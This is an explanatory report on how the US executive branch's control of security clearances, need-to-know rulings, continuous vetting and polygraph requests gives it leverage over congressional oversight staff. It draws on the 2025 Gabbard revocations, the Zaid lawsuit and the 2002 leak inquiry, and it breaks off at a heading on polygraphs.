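# Executive leverage over legislative overseers through clearances and surveillance

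## How do legislators and their staff get access to state secrets?

In the United States, congressional committees oversee the government's secret programmes, from covert operations to surveillance and advanced weapons. The executive branch runs those programmes and also controls most of what the committees need to oversee them. Its agencies decide which information is secret. They also investigate the aides who want to read it, approve or reject them, and write many of the standards for the rooms where aides read it. An agency that dislikes a committee's questions therefore has some leverage over the people who ask them.

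The overseers are the legislators on a committee that checks a secret programme, and the staff who work for them. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members by barring anyone outside Congress from questioning them about their legislative acts, such as votes and speeches, but it does not oblige an agency to give an aide a security clearance or share a file.

The arrangement developed around spying and weapons, but it would apply equally to a classified artificial general intelligence (AGI) project, meaning a secret programme, run or controlled by the state, to build or operate AGI. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The project's overseers would need cleared aides, and under present practice the same government that runs the project would grant their clearances.

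### Members need no clearance, but their staff do

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Members of Congress do not need one, because election to a constitutional office is enough. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, explains on ClearanceJobs that the president, the vice president and federal judges do not need one either. The director of the CIA needs a clearance because the Constitution does not mention that office.

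A legislator's access to secrets depends largely on committee assignments, which party leaders control. A representative who is not on the House intelligence committee may ask to see its classified holdings. The committee can provide all of them, some of them, a briefing or nothing, according to *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a report by Congress's in-house research agency, the Congressional Research Service. The committee also decides whether that representative may bring a cleared aide or take notes. For some covert operations, the executive can bypass the full intelligence committees and notify only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. House members, unlike senators, must swear a secrecy oath once in each two-year Congress before they see anything classified.

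Staff are in a weaker position. They hold no constitutional office, and both chambers generally expect them to have a clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement before they read classified material. Congress chose this arrangement, at least in part. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single rule requires all legislative staff to hold a clearance; the requirement comes from chamber manuals, committee rules and scattered statutes. For instance, *Section 4332* of the U.S. Code allows a Senate committee to require that an aide have the appropriate clearance before classified material is disclosed.

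The difference between members and staff matters because members mostly cannot do their own reading. A senator may sit on several committees, and a single secret programme can produce more documents than one person could read in a year. Members rely on aides to sift the documents and brief them, so limiting what aides may see in practice limits what members can find out.

The agency that produces information sets its classification level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Much of the material that matters for oversight carries a further control. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material, often about sources and methods, that requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance; officials write the combination as TS/SCI. A special access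 programme is a classified programme with its own access list and stricter rules than its classification level requires.

### One aide's path to a secret

On a Senate committee that oversees a secret programme, only the chair can decide which positions need a clearance and request one for a new aide. No agency has a formal say at this stage. But the chair may belong to the president's party, and an aide whom the minority wants on a tough inquiry has no other way to get a committee clearance.

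A request to clear a Senate aide goes to the Office of Senate Security, which the Senate set up in 1987. House requests go to the Sergeant at Arms, the chamber's chief law enforcement officer, who oversees a similar Office of House Security. The best public account of what happens next is *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, which the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) published in 2020 with the advocacy group Demand Progress. The Senate office gives the aide an application form and files the completed form with the appropriate executive agency. A House applicant has 30 days to complete the paperwork and must also meet with the Sergeant at Arms.

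These offices process clearance applications, but they do not run background investigations or grant clearances. Their independence from the executive branch is also limited. The Office of Senate Security's vacancy notice *Personnel Security Officer* lists both Senate rules and executive branch directives that the officer must follow. Whoever takes the job must obtain a Top Secret clearance with SCI access within 90 days. The executive therefore decides whether to clear the people who run the Senate's security office, as well as the aides who apply through it.

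The executive can first delay a clearance during the background investigation. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and other matters. In Bigley's experience, the Department of Defense most often handles congressional cases. POGO understands that the agency granting the clearance also pays for it, so Congress lacks the influence over the pace that a paying customer would have.

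An adjudicator in the executive branch then reads the file and can grant or refuse the clearance. For SCI, according to POGO, the Defense Department's central adjudication office or the intelligence agencies make that decision. The adjudicator applies the national guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets clearance policy across the government. The same guidelines and appeal procedure apply to a Senate aide and a Pentagon analyst. The House Sergeant at Arms may help a rejected applicant with an appeal but cannot file it for them.

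Bigley sees a constitutional tension here, since the executive branch decides who may help Congress oversee it. He says Congress has not tried to change the system, and leaves open whether it could clear its own staff independently. The common standard has some merit, because an agency handing over the names of its sources has good reason to want the reader in Congress to have passed the same test as its own employees. If a chamber cleared its own staff to a looser standard, agencies might share less with it.

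If the answer is yes, the aide signs the nondisclosure agreement and attends a security briefing. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee must also agree under oath to obey Senate rules. These steps are quick, and Congress mostly controls them.

A clearance only makes an aide eligible to see secrets. Someone must also decide that the aide has a "need to know", meaning that their work requires a particular secret. Congress and the executive disagree about who makes that decision. Under congressional rules, POGO reports, the relevant congressional office decides. The executive's position is that the agency where the information originated decides. Since that agency holds the documents, its view tends to prevail unless the committee is prepared to contest it. Even Senator Chris Murphy's 2019 proposal to give more senators an SCI-cleared aide expressly preserved the precedence of the executive's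 need-to-know decisions, according to the draft POGO reprints.

Need to know lets an agency control access more precisely than the clearance itself does. The agency can refuse it just by judging that an aide can do the job without a particular document, and can make that judgment afresh for every programme. Refusing a clearance is harder, because the agency must find fault with the person under published guidelines, and the person can appeal. Special access programmes restrict access further, because each keeps its own access list. In the Senate, the chair and ranking member decide committee staff's access to these programmes in coordination with the intelligence agencies. For nuclear secrets, House staff must also justify their access in writing under Department of Energy rules.

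The last requirement is a secure place to store and read the material. The House may store Top Secret and special access material only in a SCIF, a room certified for storing and discussing SCI. An intelligence community directive sets the standard for certification. The Senate allows an approved container or a vault, but the vault must meet Defense Department requirements, and neither Top Secret nor special access material may be kept in a senator's personal office. Both chambers have their own secure space. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Sergeant at Arms* (2025), the Office of House Security stores classified documents and provides a place to read them. But when an agency will not allow its documents to be taken to Capitol Hill, overseers have to read them where the agency chooses.

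### How many aides may hold a clearance

Both chambers limit the number of clearances for members' personal offices, and both say they want it kept to the absolute minimum. This reduces the number of people who could leak secrets. The Congressional Research Service describes the limits as of May 2026, but for the Senate it relies on a manual from November 2020, and Senate practice has changed since then.

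In November 2021 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that every senator could put forward one personal aide for TS/SCI clearance. This was in addition to each senator's existing allocation, according to The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021). First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021), an article in a newsletter about Congress, welcomed the change and noted that the House had no equivalent.

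| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared personal aides per member | Two | Two, plus one cleared fellow or detailee from an agency and one cleared system administrator |
| Extra aide for committee work | None listed | One, for senators on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or the Appropriations subcommittees for defence and for foreign operations |
| SCI for personal aides | Barred, including for aides shared with a committee | One aide per senator since the 2021 announcement |
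| Interim clearances | None | None, according to POGO in 2020 |
| New clearances in a retiring member's last year | None | None, according to POGO in 2020 |
| Exceptions | None listed | The majority or minority leader may grant a waiver |

The SCI bar is the most important of these limits because so much secret material now carries the SCI label. Issue One, a political reform group, said the amount of TS/SCI information tripled between 2007 and 2017. Murphy told Bloomberg Government, in *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, that only 37 of the 100 senators had access to an aide with SCI clearance before the Senate changed its practice. The rest had to rely on what colleagues or committee staff chose to tell them. Most House members still do.

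Committee staff are the main exception, and the Senate intelligence committee has gone furthest. In October 2004 the Senate voted 79 to 6 to let each member of that committee choose one designated aide on its staff. The aide works from the committee's offices and has the same access to its records as other committee staff, as the chair and vice chair determine. First Branch Forecast reported in 2021 that members of the House intelligence committee had asked for their own SCI-cleared aides without success, and the House bar remains in force.

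In April 2019, only 637 Senate staff had active clearances, 284 of them at TS/SCI level. POGO could find no public count for the House. In the executive branch, about 1.19 million people held Top Secret clearances and had access to classified information in October 2017. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because most of those people operate secret programmes and a committee does not need an aide for each of them. But it does show how few people in Congress could follow a technical programme in detail. A committee overseeing a classified AGI project would want aides who understand machine learning, and would have to find them within the same small allocation of clearances.

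The agencies helped set these limits. In the late 1970s CIA director Stansfield Turner agreed with House Speaker Tip O'Neill to change the number of personal aides with clearances, as part of a drive to clear fewer people across the whole government. At the time 431 congressional staff, including those at support agencies, held compartmented clearances and another 591 held Secret or Top Secret ones. The number of people with clearances in the executive branch has since grown.

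### How long the process takes

Nobody outside the system can say how long a congressional aide waits for a clearance. In 2020, POGO had heard only anecdotal reports of lengthy delays. By then, the House Appropriations Committee had asked the Sergeant at Arms for two annual reports on average and median times, partly to learn whether requests from Congress were processed as quickly as the executive branch's own. Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer also proposed an amendment to require public counts of congressional staff with clearances, but it was out of order. No regular statistics appear to have been published since.

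Figures from the executive branch are not always reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the State Department gave ODNI inaccurate data on the speed of its clearance process in fiscal year 2019.

A delayed computer system probably adds to the wait for clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most background checks, is building the system, which the Defense Department meant to finish in 2019 and DCSA now expects in 2027 or 2028. The delay has held up wider reforms meant to improve how clearances are issued, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a summary of a congressional hearing. In *Overbaugh Written Statement*, Overbaugh (2026) told Congress on DCSA's behalf that the agency would keep missing its targets without deep reform.

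A slow clearance for a Senate aide is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, because problems in the vetting system can also cause delays. Those same problems would hide any retaliation. A chair who suspects an agency of delaying an application has no published congressional average to compare it with. Delays also hurt Congress more than they hurt agencies, because new agency employees can often start work on an interim clearance, while congressional aides have to wait for the full one.

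### Continuous vetting

Until recently, an aide who passed the investigation could expect no other full check for years. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024), a public notice, describes a system that now searches records automatically between those reinvestigations and generates alerts about possible security concerns. The system is part of continuous vetting, a broader programme that allows officials to review a cleared person's background at any time. Under *Section 11001* of the U.S. Code, agencies may use government and commercial databases, consumer reporting agencies and social media, and may collect information about lawsuits, criminal cases and creditworthiness.

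ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Policy System* (2024) applies clearance policy to anyone working in the legislative branch whose investigation or clearance decision the executive branch handles. This includes nearly every cleared congressional aide, but the policy excludes members of Congress.

Those aides are probably enrolled in continuous vetting, but neither chamber seems to have confirmed this in public. DCSA had enrolled every Defense Department clearance holder by October 2021, according to *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program* (Reff, 2021). The Defense Department handles many congressional cases. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of agencies in charge of vetting reform, reports in its *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* that national security personnel across the government are already enrolled. Neither source mentions Congress.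 Enrolment also may not mean that a person is being continuously vetted. At another hearing, a GAO witness agreed that all clearance holders were enrolled but understood that some were not yet undergoing continuous vetting, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

It is also unclear who would receive an alert about a Senate aide. ODNI (2018) explained in an earlier notice that the department sponsoring a person for a clearance enrols that person, and the list of people covered ended with the loose category "other sponsored individuals". An alert about an aide would therefore most likely go first to an executive agency, often the Defense Department. No public rule appears to require that agency to tell the committee's chair, and none appears to prevent it from passing the alert to an agency that the aide is investigating.

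There are sound reasons for the checks. An aide with access to intelligence sources who falls into debt is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and the debt should not go unnoticed for years. But continuous vetting also gives the executive a steady supply of personal information about the people who oversee it, which it used to get only occasionally. The Senate already provides some of this information, since its personnel security officers send outside agencies the reports that cleared staff are required to make.

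## Can the executive take away a congressional aide's clearance?

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of at least two serving congressional aides, and no court appears to have ruled on whether she had the authority to do so. The law strongly favours the executive when officials have judged that a particular person is a security risk. It is less settled when they revoke a clearance without making that judgment or as punishment, and courts have barely considered how the law applies to people who work for Congress.

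### The August 2025 revocations

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including senior intelligence officers and people who had left government years before. At least two worked in Congress for Democratic lawmakers, according to Miller, Nakashima and Strobel in *Continuing purge, Gabbard revokes security clearances of 37 current, former officials*. One was Maher Bitar, Senator Adam Schiff's national security adviser. A second appears to be Thomas West, whom an AI-assisted summary in The Washington Times (2025) identified as a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staffer.

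In her memo, which House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) quoted in a letter to her, Gabbard gave four grounds: politicising or weaponising intelligence, failing to safeguard classified information, failing to meet professional standards of analysis, and other conduct that damaged the trust needed for access. She accused the 37 of some or all of these without saying who had done what, so readers could not tell whether Bitar was supposed to have leaked a secret or produced a poor analysis. Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* noted that she gave no evidence in the memo or in her post announcing it.

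The people on the list have a clearer political connection than any shared security concern. More than two dozen of the 37 had signed a 2019 letter supporting the House's impeachment inquiry into President Trump. Three weeks before the announcement, the activist Laura Loomer posted a link to that letter and called for signatories to lose their clearances. She had also complained about Bitar's clearance, according to The Hill's *Gabbard strips security clearances of 37 intelligence officials*. Bitar had worked on the House intelligence committee for Schiff, who led the case for that impeachment.

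Some people on the list apparently had no clearance, which suggests that no adjudicator had reviewed each person's file. Mark Feierstein, a former White House official, told Miller and colleagues that he had not held one since 2021. Charles Kupchan, who left the White House in 2017, assumed that his had lapsed.

An agency that wants to revoke a clearance normally tells the holder why, lets them respond and offers an appeal. Kupchan and others said they received no warning and no chance to respond before Gabbard published their names. The House Democrats asked her whether she had followed established procedures, what evidence she had on each person and whether she had consulted the security officials at their agencies. The Democrats received the memo only after it became public. They pointed out that one person on the list was reportedly a CIA officer under cover and another was leading the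 National Security Agency's work on artificial intelligence.

Gabbard publicly defended the revocations by calling a clearance "a privilege, not a right", North Shore News' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials* reported. Her aide Alexa Henning said that people who politicise intelligence should not have access to the country's most sensitive matters. The Washington Times, citing intelligence sources, reported a more specific allegation, that Bitar had attended a White House meeting in December 2016 at which officials allegedly settled the conclusions of an assessment of Russian election interference before anyone had drafted it. A spokesperson for Schiff defended Bitar as a trusted and experienced professional.

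The allegation about the 2016 meeting, if true, concerns the executive's own deliberations, not Bitar's work for Schiff. The administration could therefore argue that it was judging a former official's record and that his current employer was irrelevant. But the revocation affected the senator who employed him. An unnamed U.S. official told Miller and colleagues that revoking a Senate staffer's clearance "gets very close to, if not over, the line" of impeding congressional oversight. The House Democrats also raised the separation of powers. Warner (2025) called the revocations a reckless abuse of the clearance process in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard's Abuse and Politicization*. He and the Republican senator Susan Collins had already introduced a bill to ban political revocations.

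No public account seems to establish whether Bitar or West regained access, or how their offices managed without it. If Bitar was the one personal aide Schiff could have with TS/SCI clearance, Schiff would have had to find a replacement, and the executive would have had to clear that person.

### The Nuccio case

An executive branch official who loses his clearance may still lack it when he goes to work for Congress, as happened to Richard Nuccio in the 1990s. In 1995, while working on Guatemala at the State Department, Nuccio told Robert Torricelli, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to the killings of an American innkeeper and a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. Torricelli made the allegations public. In December 1996 the CIA's director, John Deutch, took away Nuccio's clearance. Nuccio soon left the State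 Department to work for Torricelli, who had just entered the Senate.

The CIA had a legitimate security complaint, since Nuccio had disclosed a secret about an informant without his superiors' permission. But the head of the CIA, which the disclosure had embarrassed, made the final decision on his clearance. That decision also made Nuccio less useful to Torricelli, who had hired him as an expert on Guatemala, because he probably could not read the CIA's files on the country.

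The Nuccio case is still a weak precedent for revoking a serving aide's clearance, because he was an executive official when Deutch acted against him, and Deutch was responding to something Nuccio had done in that role. The people Gabbard acted against already worked for Congress.

The dispute helped lead to the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The Act gave intelligence employees a way to take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees through an inspector general, an agency's internal investigator, who reports to the agency's head and to Congress. It did not forbid agencies to revoke a whistleblower's clearance in retaliation. In 2014, Congress barred agencies from using clearances to retaliate against government employees who lawfully report wrongdoing or help others do so. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (Follansbee, Spitzer and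 colleagues, 2026) cites the 2014 law as proof that Congress can limit the president's power over clearances. But the law usually does not protect an aide who questions an agency on a senator's behalf, because the aide is usually neither reporting wrongdoing nor helping someone else report it.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Egan*

The leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), did not involve Congress. The Navy denied a civilian worker the clearance his job required. It based the denial on his criminal record, after giving him a chance to respond. He lost the job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

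The Court decided that the board could not review clearance decisions, for two main reasons. The Constitution gives the president authority to control access to national security information. And a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, which an outside body without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly second-guess. The Court also said that nobody has a right to a clearance.

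In *Egan*, the Court called the question narrow. It assumed that the board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job needed one and whether the worker had received the procedures he was owed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the government's brief in *Egan*, which accepted that the board could examine procedure.

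Later courts extended *Egan* from an administrative board to the courts themselves, and from employment law to claims under the Constitution. They also found limits. These are some of the main rulings from the federal courts in Washington:

| Case | Who sued | What they challenged | Would the court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (1993) | A union of federal employees | Vetting questions that allegedly violated privacy and the right against self-incrimination | Yes |
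| *Oryszak* (2009) | A Secret Service agent | An agency's judgment of the risk in granting access | No |
| *Rattigan* (2012) | An FBI employee | A security review allegedly prompted by a colleague's knowingly false report | Yes |
| *Lee* (2024) | A Justice Department employee | The basis for a revocation, including on free speech grounds | No |
| *Zaid* (2025) | A private lawyer | A revocation without any individual assessment | Yes, but the government has appealed |

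The courts have mostly refused to review the judgment that a person is too risky to hold a clearance, but they have agreed to review how officials reached it. In *Greenberg*, the appeals court gave the example that even if the president had unlimited power to choose who sees secrets, the government could not search employees at random without warrants to help it choose.

*Lee* goes furthest in the executive's favour. The appeals court held that judges cannot review the merits of a clearance decision even when the holder says it violated the Constitution. But this holding applies only "absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion in this area", which suggests that Congress could change that rule by passing a law.

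Neither these people nor the worker in *Egan* worked for a legislator. The reasoning in *Egan* could still apply to an aide, because the president's authority over classified information does not obviously depend on who employs the person with access to it. But the Supreme Court was considering how the executive manages its own workforce, and had no reason to ask whether the president may use the same power on people whose job is to check the executive.

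### The Zaid lawsuit

The closest current test is the case of Mark Zaid, a private lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In 2019 he represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and later suggested suing him for treason.

In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. Gabbard announced the revocation in March. In a memo on 22 March, Trump told every agency to end access for Zaid and others, saying it was "no longer in the national interest".

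Zaid sued in May 2025, and on 23 December Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the memo against him. *Greenberg* allows courts to hear a challenge to the method of revoking a clearance, even though *Lee* bars them from reviewing the security judgment itself. Ali treated the lawsuit as a challenge to the method because the government had admitted that no agency assessed Zaid individually before revoking his clearance. Ali also noted that Trump's memo did not mention national security.

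Ali found that Zaid was likely to win on three claims. The first was free speech, because Ali found, on the evidence so far, that the government had revoked Zaid's clearance only because he worked for clients opposed to it. The second was due process, because the government had obstructed Zaid's career and publicly accused him of disloyalty without a hearing. The third was his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

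The order was due to take effect on 13 January 2026, Law & Crime reported. The government appealed but said it would comply in the meantime. It also left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

The appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists it as awaiting a decision, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, whose docket was last updated in July, describes it as ongoing. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled, so Ali's order is the latest known decision.

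On the same day, the court heard related appeals over orders Trump had issued against four law firms, partly to strip their lawyers of clearances. Lower courts had struck down all four orders. The Justice Department made little headway at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, although judges' questions do not reliably predict how they will rule.

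Bitar or West could borrow much of Zaid's argument. Gabbard named them publicly, accused the whole group of serious misconduct and seems to have given nobody a hearing. But unlike Trump's memo on Zaid, hers cited security grounds, including failure to protect classified information, so the government could say she made the kind of judgment that *Lee* puts beyond review. The aides could reply that she assessed nobody individually, because she made one set of alternative charges against 37 people, some of whom had no clearance. That reply looks strong on the known facts, but Ali's ruling does not bind other judges, and Gabbard may hold evidence she has not published.

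Even a victory on these grounds would give an aide a fair process, but not necessarily a clearance. Suppose an agency angry about an inquiry told an aide it was concerned about foreign contacts, listened to the reply and then revoked the clearance. Under *Lee*, a court in Washington would probably refuse to consider whether the concern was an excuse, so aides have less protection against retaliation that follows the required procedure than against retaliation that skips it.

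### Does the power stop at another branch's staff?

The best argument for unreviewable control is that a foreign intelligence service gets the same secrets by recruiting a Senate aide as by recruiting a CIA analyst. If the executive couldn't revoke an aide's clearance on its own, an agency that suspected an aide of spying might need a committee chair's agreement before cutting off access. And if the aide could sue, the agency might have to reveal in court how it came to suspect them. Judges have no special skill in predicting who will betray a secret, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Egan*. Congress has also largely accepted the executive's clearance system. When an aide loses clearance, members can still read the material themselves and ask for another aide.

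In February 2026, the government told the appeals court that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to the executive and that judges may not second-guess them (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, 2026). At the May hearing, its lawyer said that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had acted because of someone's race or religion, or because they had refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). On that view, a president could revoke the clearance of every aide on a committee because it had opened an inquiry, and no court could examine the reason.

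One argument for a limit is that Congress cannot perform its constitutional role of overseeing secret programmes if the executive decides who may help it. Follansbee and colleagues object that the government is claiming a veto over which lawyers its opponents may use in cases involving secrets. A power to remove aides at will would give the executive a similar veto over who advises a senator. An aide could also argue that revoking a clearance over work on an impeachment punishes a legislative act, which is close to what the Speech or Debate Clause is meant to prevent.

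The case for keeping courts out of national security personnel decisions also has limits. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims against the agency. And presidents do not always use clearances to protect secrets. Follansbee and colleagues describe how Trump suspended the clearances of everyone at the law firm Paul Weiss on 14 March 2025. A week later, with no finding that the lawyers had become less of a security risk, he reversed the order after the firm agreed to policy changes and the equivalent of $40 million in free legal work.

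The security argument justifies letting the executive cut off an aide's access quickly, but not preventing everyone outside the executive from ever asking for the reasons afterwards. If an aide sued, a court might still avoid the question, because judges often hesitate to settle disputes between the other two branches. They could tell Congress to protect its staff through legislation or its control of agency budgets.

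### Pressure without a revocation

The executive can restrict an aide's work without revoking a clearance. For example, it can delay granting one in the first place, and ordinary backlogs can disguise the delay. If the executive never decides on the application, the aide has no refusal to appeal.

The courts may offer little help. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a former Department of Homeland Security worker. He said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for his complaints of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The court held that *Egan* limits review of such claims but does not remove a court's jurisdiction, its basic power to hear the case. The plaintiff worked for the executive, so the ruling does not settle what would happen to a Senate aide. But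 an aide who alleged deliberate delay would probably face the same objection.

An agency can also leave an aide's clearance in place but refuse them a particular secret by deciding that they have no need to know it. It can soften the refusal by telling the committee that a different aide may read the file. The rulings on clearance procedures would be of limited use to the refused aide, because they still have a clearance. Such refusals rarely leave a public record, so it is hard to tell how often agencies use them to obstruct an inquiry.

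The executive also has leverage over aides through their future careers. Bitar moved from the House intelligence committee to the White House's National Security Council, then back to Congress as Schiff's adviser. These jobs depend on a clearance. An aide who hopes to work at an intelligence agency or one of its contractors may need approval from the officials they are now questioning. Senators do not face the same risk because their access comes with their office.

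The effect of losing a clearance depends on the person's work. In September 2025 a senior intelligence official played down the effect of Gabbard's revocations on potential witnesses in one of the administration's own investigations. The official told Axios (*Own goal*, 2025) that a clearance only lets people see new material, and that losing it does not mean they have to forget what they know.

That may be true of a witness describing past events, but an aide has to read new documents every week. Zaid's experience is a better guide to what an aide would lose. After the revocation, he turned away many clients. The CIA and other agencies refused him access to classified material, including documents he had filed himself. He could no longer see a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client write.

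## Can overseers be made to take lie-detector tests?

Members of Congress can refuse a lie-detector test, or polygraph, and still see secrets, because they do not need a clearance. Their aides have less freedom to refuse because the executive controls the clearances they need, although no public rule appears to make the test a condition of access for legislative staff. This difference mattered in 2002, when the FBI asked members of both intelligence committees and their aides whether they would take polygraphs.

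### The 2002 leak investigation

In 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees held a joint inquiry into why the FBI, the CIA and other agencies had failed to prevent the September 11 attacks. At a closed session in June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) discussed two Arabic messages that the agency had intercepted on 10 September 2001 but had not translated until 12 September. One read "Tomorrow is zero hour" and the other "The match is about to begin".

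CNN broadcast the messages on 19 June. *FBI collects media contacts from Senate Committee* (LaFleur, 2002) dates the briefing to the day before, but a National Journal report quoted in *Senate Ethics Committee Clears Shelby* (Crooks and Liars, 2005) dates it to the same day.

Vice President Dick Cheney called the committees' chairs, Senator Bob Graham and Representative Porter Goss, to complain. The committees' leaders then asked for an FBI investigation, partly to protect themselves from suggestions of a cover-up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Major battle brewing over leaks in Senate*. The leak was especially embarrassing because Graham and Goss had argued that their committees could handle the September 11 inquiry discreetly.

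By mid-July agents were interviewing staff and asking whether they would take a lie-detector test. One aide replied that the committee's members would have to decide, according to a Los Angeles Times story carried in Dawn's *FBI plans to plug loopholes* (2002).

By early August agents had questioned nearly all 37 members and asked many of them about polygraphs. Most said they would refuse, Priest reported in *FBI Leak Probe Irks Lawmakers*. They cited the separation of powers and the test's unreliability. Richard Shelby, the top Republican on the Senate committee, also said that courts do not admit the results and that both parties' leaders had advised against taking the test. Nancy Pelosi, the top Democrat on the House committee, accepted questioning under oath but objected to a polygraph. Guggenheim (2002) found one member, the Republican Saxby Chambliss, willing to take the test if it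 would help stop leaks. The FBI did not pursue its request to the lawmakers.

No public source seems to establish that any congressional aide took the polygraph test. Priest wrote that agents had questioned 60 people, including congressional staff and officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the NSA. Fox News reported that about 60 such employees had taken polygraphs, but it may have misread the same account.

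In a letter of 7 August, the FBI then requested phone logs, schedules and other evidence of senators' and aides' contacts with reporters between noon on 18 June and 3:15 p.m. on 19 June, according to Fox News' *FBI Seeks Records From Senators for Leak Probe*. The Associated Press reached 13 of the Senate committee's 17 members, and all said they were complying. The House committee does not seem to have received a similar request. Investigators in later leak inquiries obtained such records from phone and internet companies instead.

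In 2004 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that investigators had concluded that Shelby leaked the messages. According to CBS News' *Senator Said To Leak Secret Info*, the Post said he had given them to reporters from CNN and Fox News, and Fox did not air them. Shelby denied ever knowingly compromising classified information. According to the Post account quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Shelby Leaked Classified Material*, CNN had cited two congressional sources. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a second.

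The Justice Department brought no charges and referred the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee in July 2004. The committee dropped it in November 2005, for reasons Benen called "a little murky" in *Shelby gets away with controversial leak*.

### Who should investigate a leak from Congress?

The FBI was investigating the committees at their own request. Shelby complained that they were examining the bureau's "huge failures" at the same time. In CBS News' *No Lie*, Charles Tiefer, a law professor and former House lawyer, warned that the FBI could now open dossiers on every member and aide, which would discourage criticism of the bureau. Questions about an aide's contacts could also reveal which FBI employees had been helping the committees' inquiry.

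Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, had little sympathy, because the committees had asked for the investigation. A law enforcement official said that polygraphs were a standard part of FBI investigations, meant to clear people of suspicion, and always voluntary. Both points fairly answer any claim that the executive had forced its way into Congress. But the committees' leaders had invited the FBI under pressure from the vice president, and the aides had not asked for the investigation.

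Congress could have investigated the leak itself. The Congressional Research Service explains that each chamber's security staff handle suspected breaches by employees, and the ethics committees can investigate leaks by members. The Senate's security office may also refer a deliberate breach to the Justice Department. Congress had some precedent for policing itself. In 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy had to leave the intelligence committee after he gave a reporter access to a draft report on the Iran-contra affair.

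Senators who judge a colleague also have a conflict of interest. Roll Call's *Ethics Weighs Shelby Referral* (2004) reported that Pat Roberts, one of the Ethics Committee's six members when it received the Shelby case, also chaired the intelligence committee. An FBI inquiry reduced the risk that senators would protect a colleague, but it gave the bureau power over its critics while they were still working on their findings.

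### What "voluntary" means for an aide

A member who refuses a polygraph keeps their seat and access, so the main risk is political embarrassment. Aides are more exposed because they depend on clearances that the executive can reopen.

The FBI considered every polygraph test of its own workforce voluntary because anyone could refuse, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006). It counted consent as voluntary even if the person agreed only to avoid the consequences of refusing. An employee who refused a mandatory test could lose access to sensitive information, face a clearance review or be disciplined. Losing a clearance could lead to dismissal.

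FBI policy barred the bureau from punishing an employee solely because of a test result. But the bureau could investigate an unexplained result and move the employee out of sensitive work during the investigation.

A Senate aide who refused a lie-detector test would not face FBI staff discipline, but an agency could review the aide's clearance or decide that the aide no longer needed to know a particular secret. It would not have to cite the refusal, and courts have been reluctant to question security judgments. An aide is therefore safer if the whole committee refuses together, because an agency would find it harder to single out one person.

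The Congressional Accountability Act generally bars congressional offices from requiring or requesting that an employee take a polygraph, or punishing one who refuses, according to the Office of Compliance's 2003 fact sheet *Polygraph Protection Act*. The ban has an exception for people involved in intelligence or counterintelligence activities who have access to top secret information. This exception may cover intelligence committee aides, who are among the staff most likely to face such a request. Because the ban applies to congressional employers, it would not obviously stop the FBI from asking staff to take a polygraph.

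### How a polygraph works

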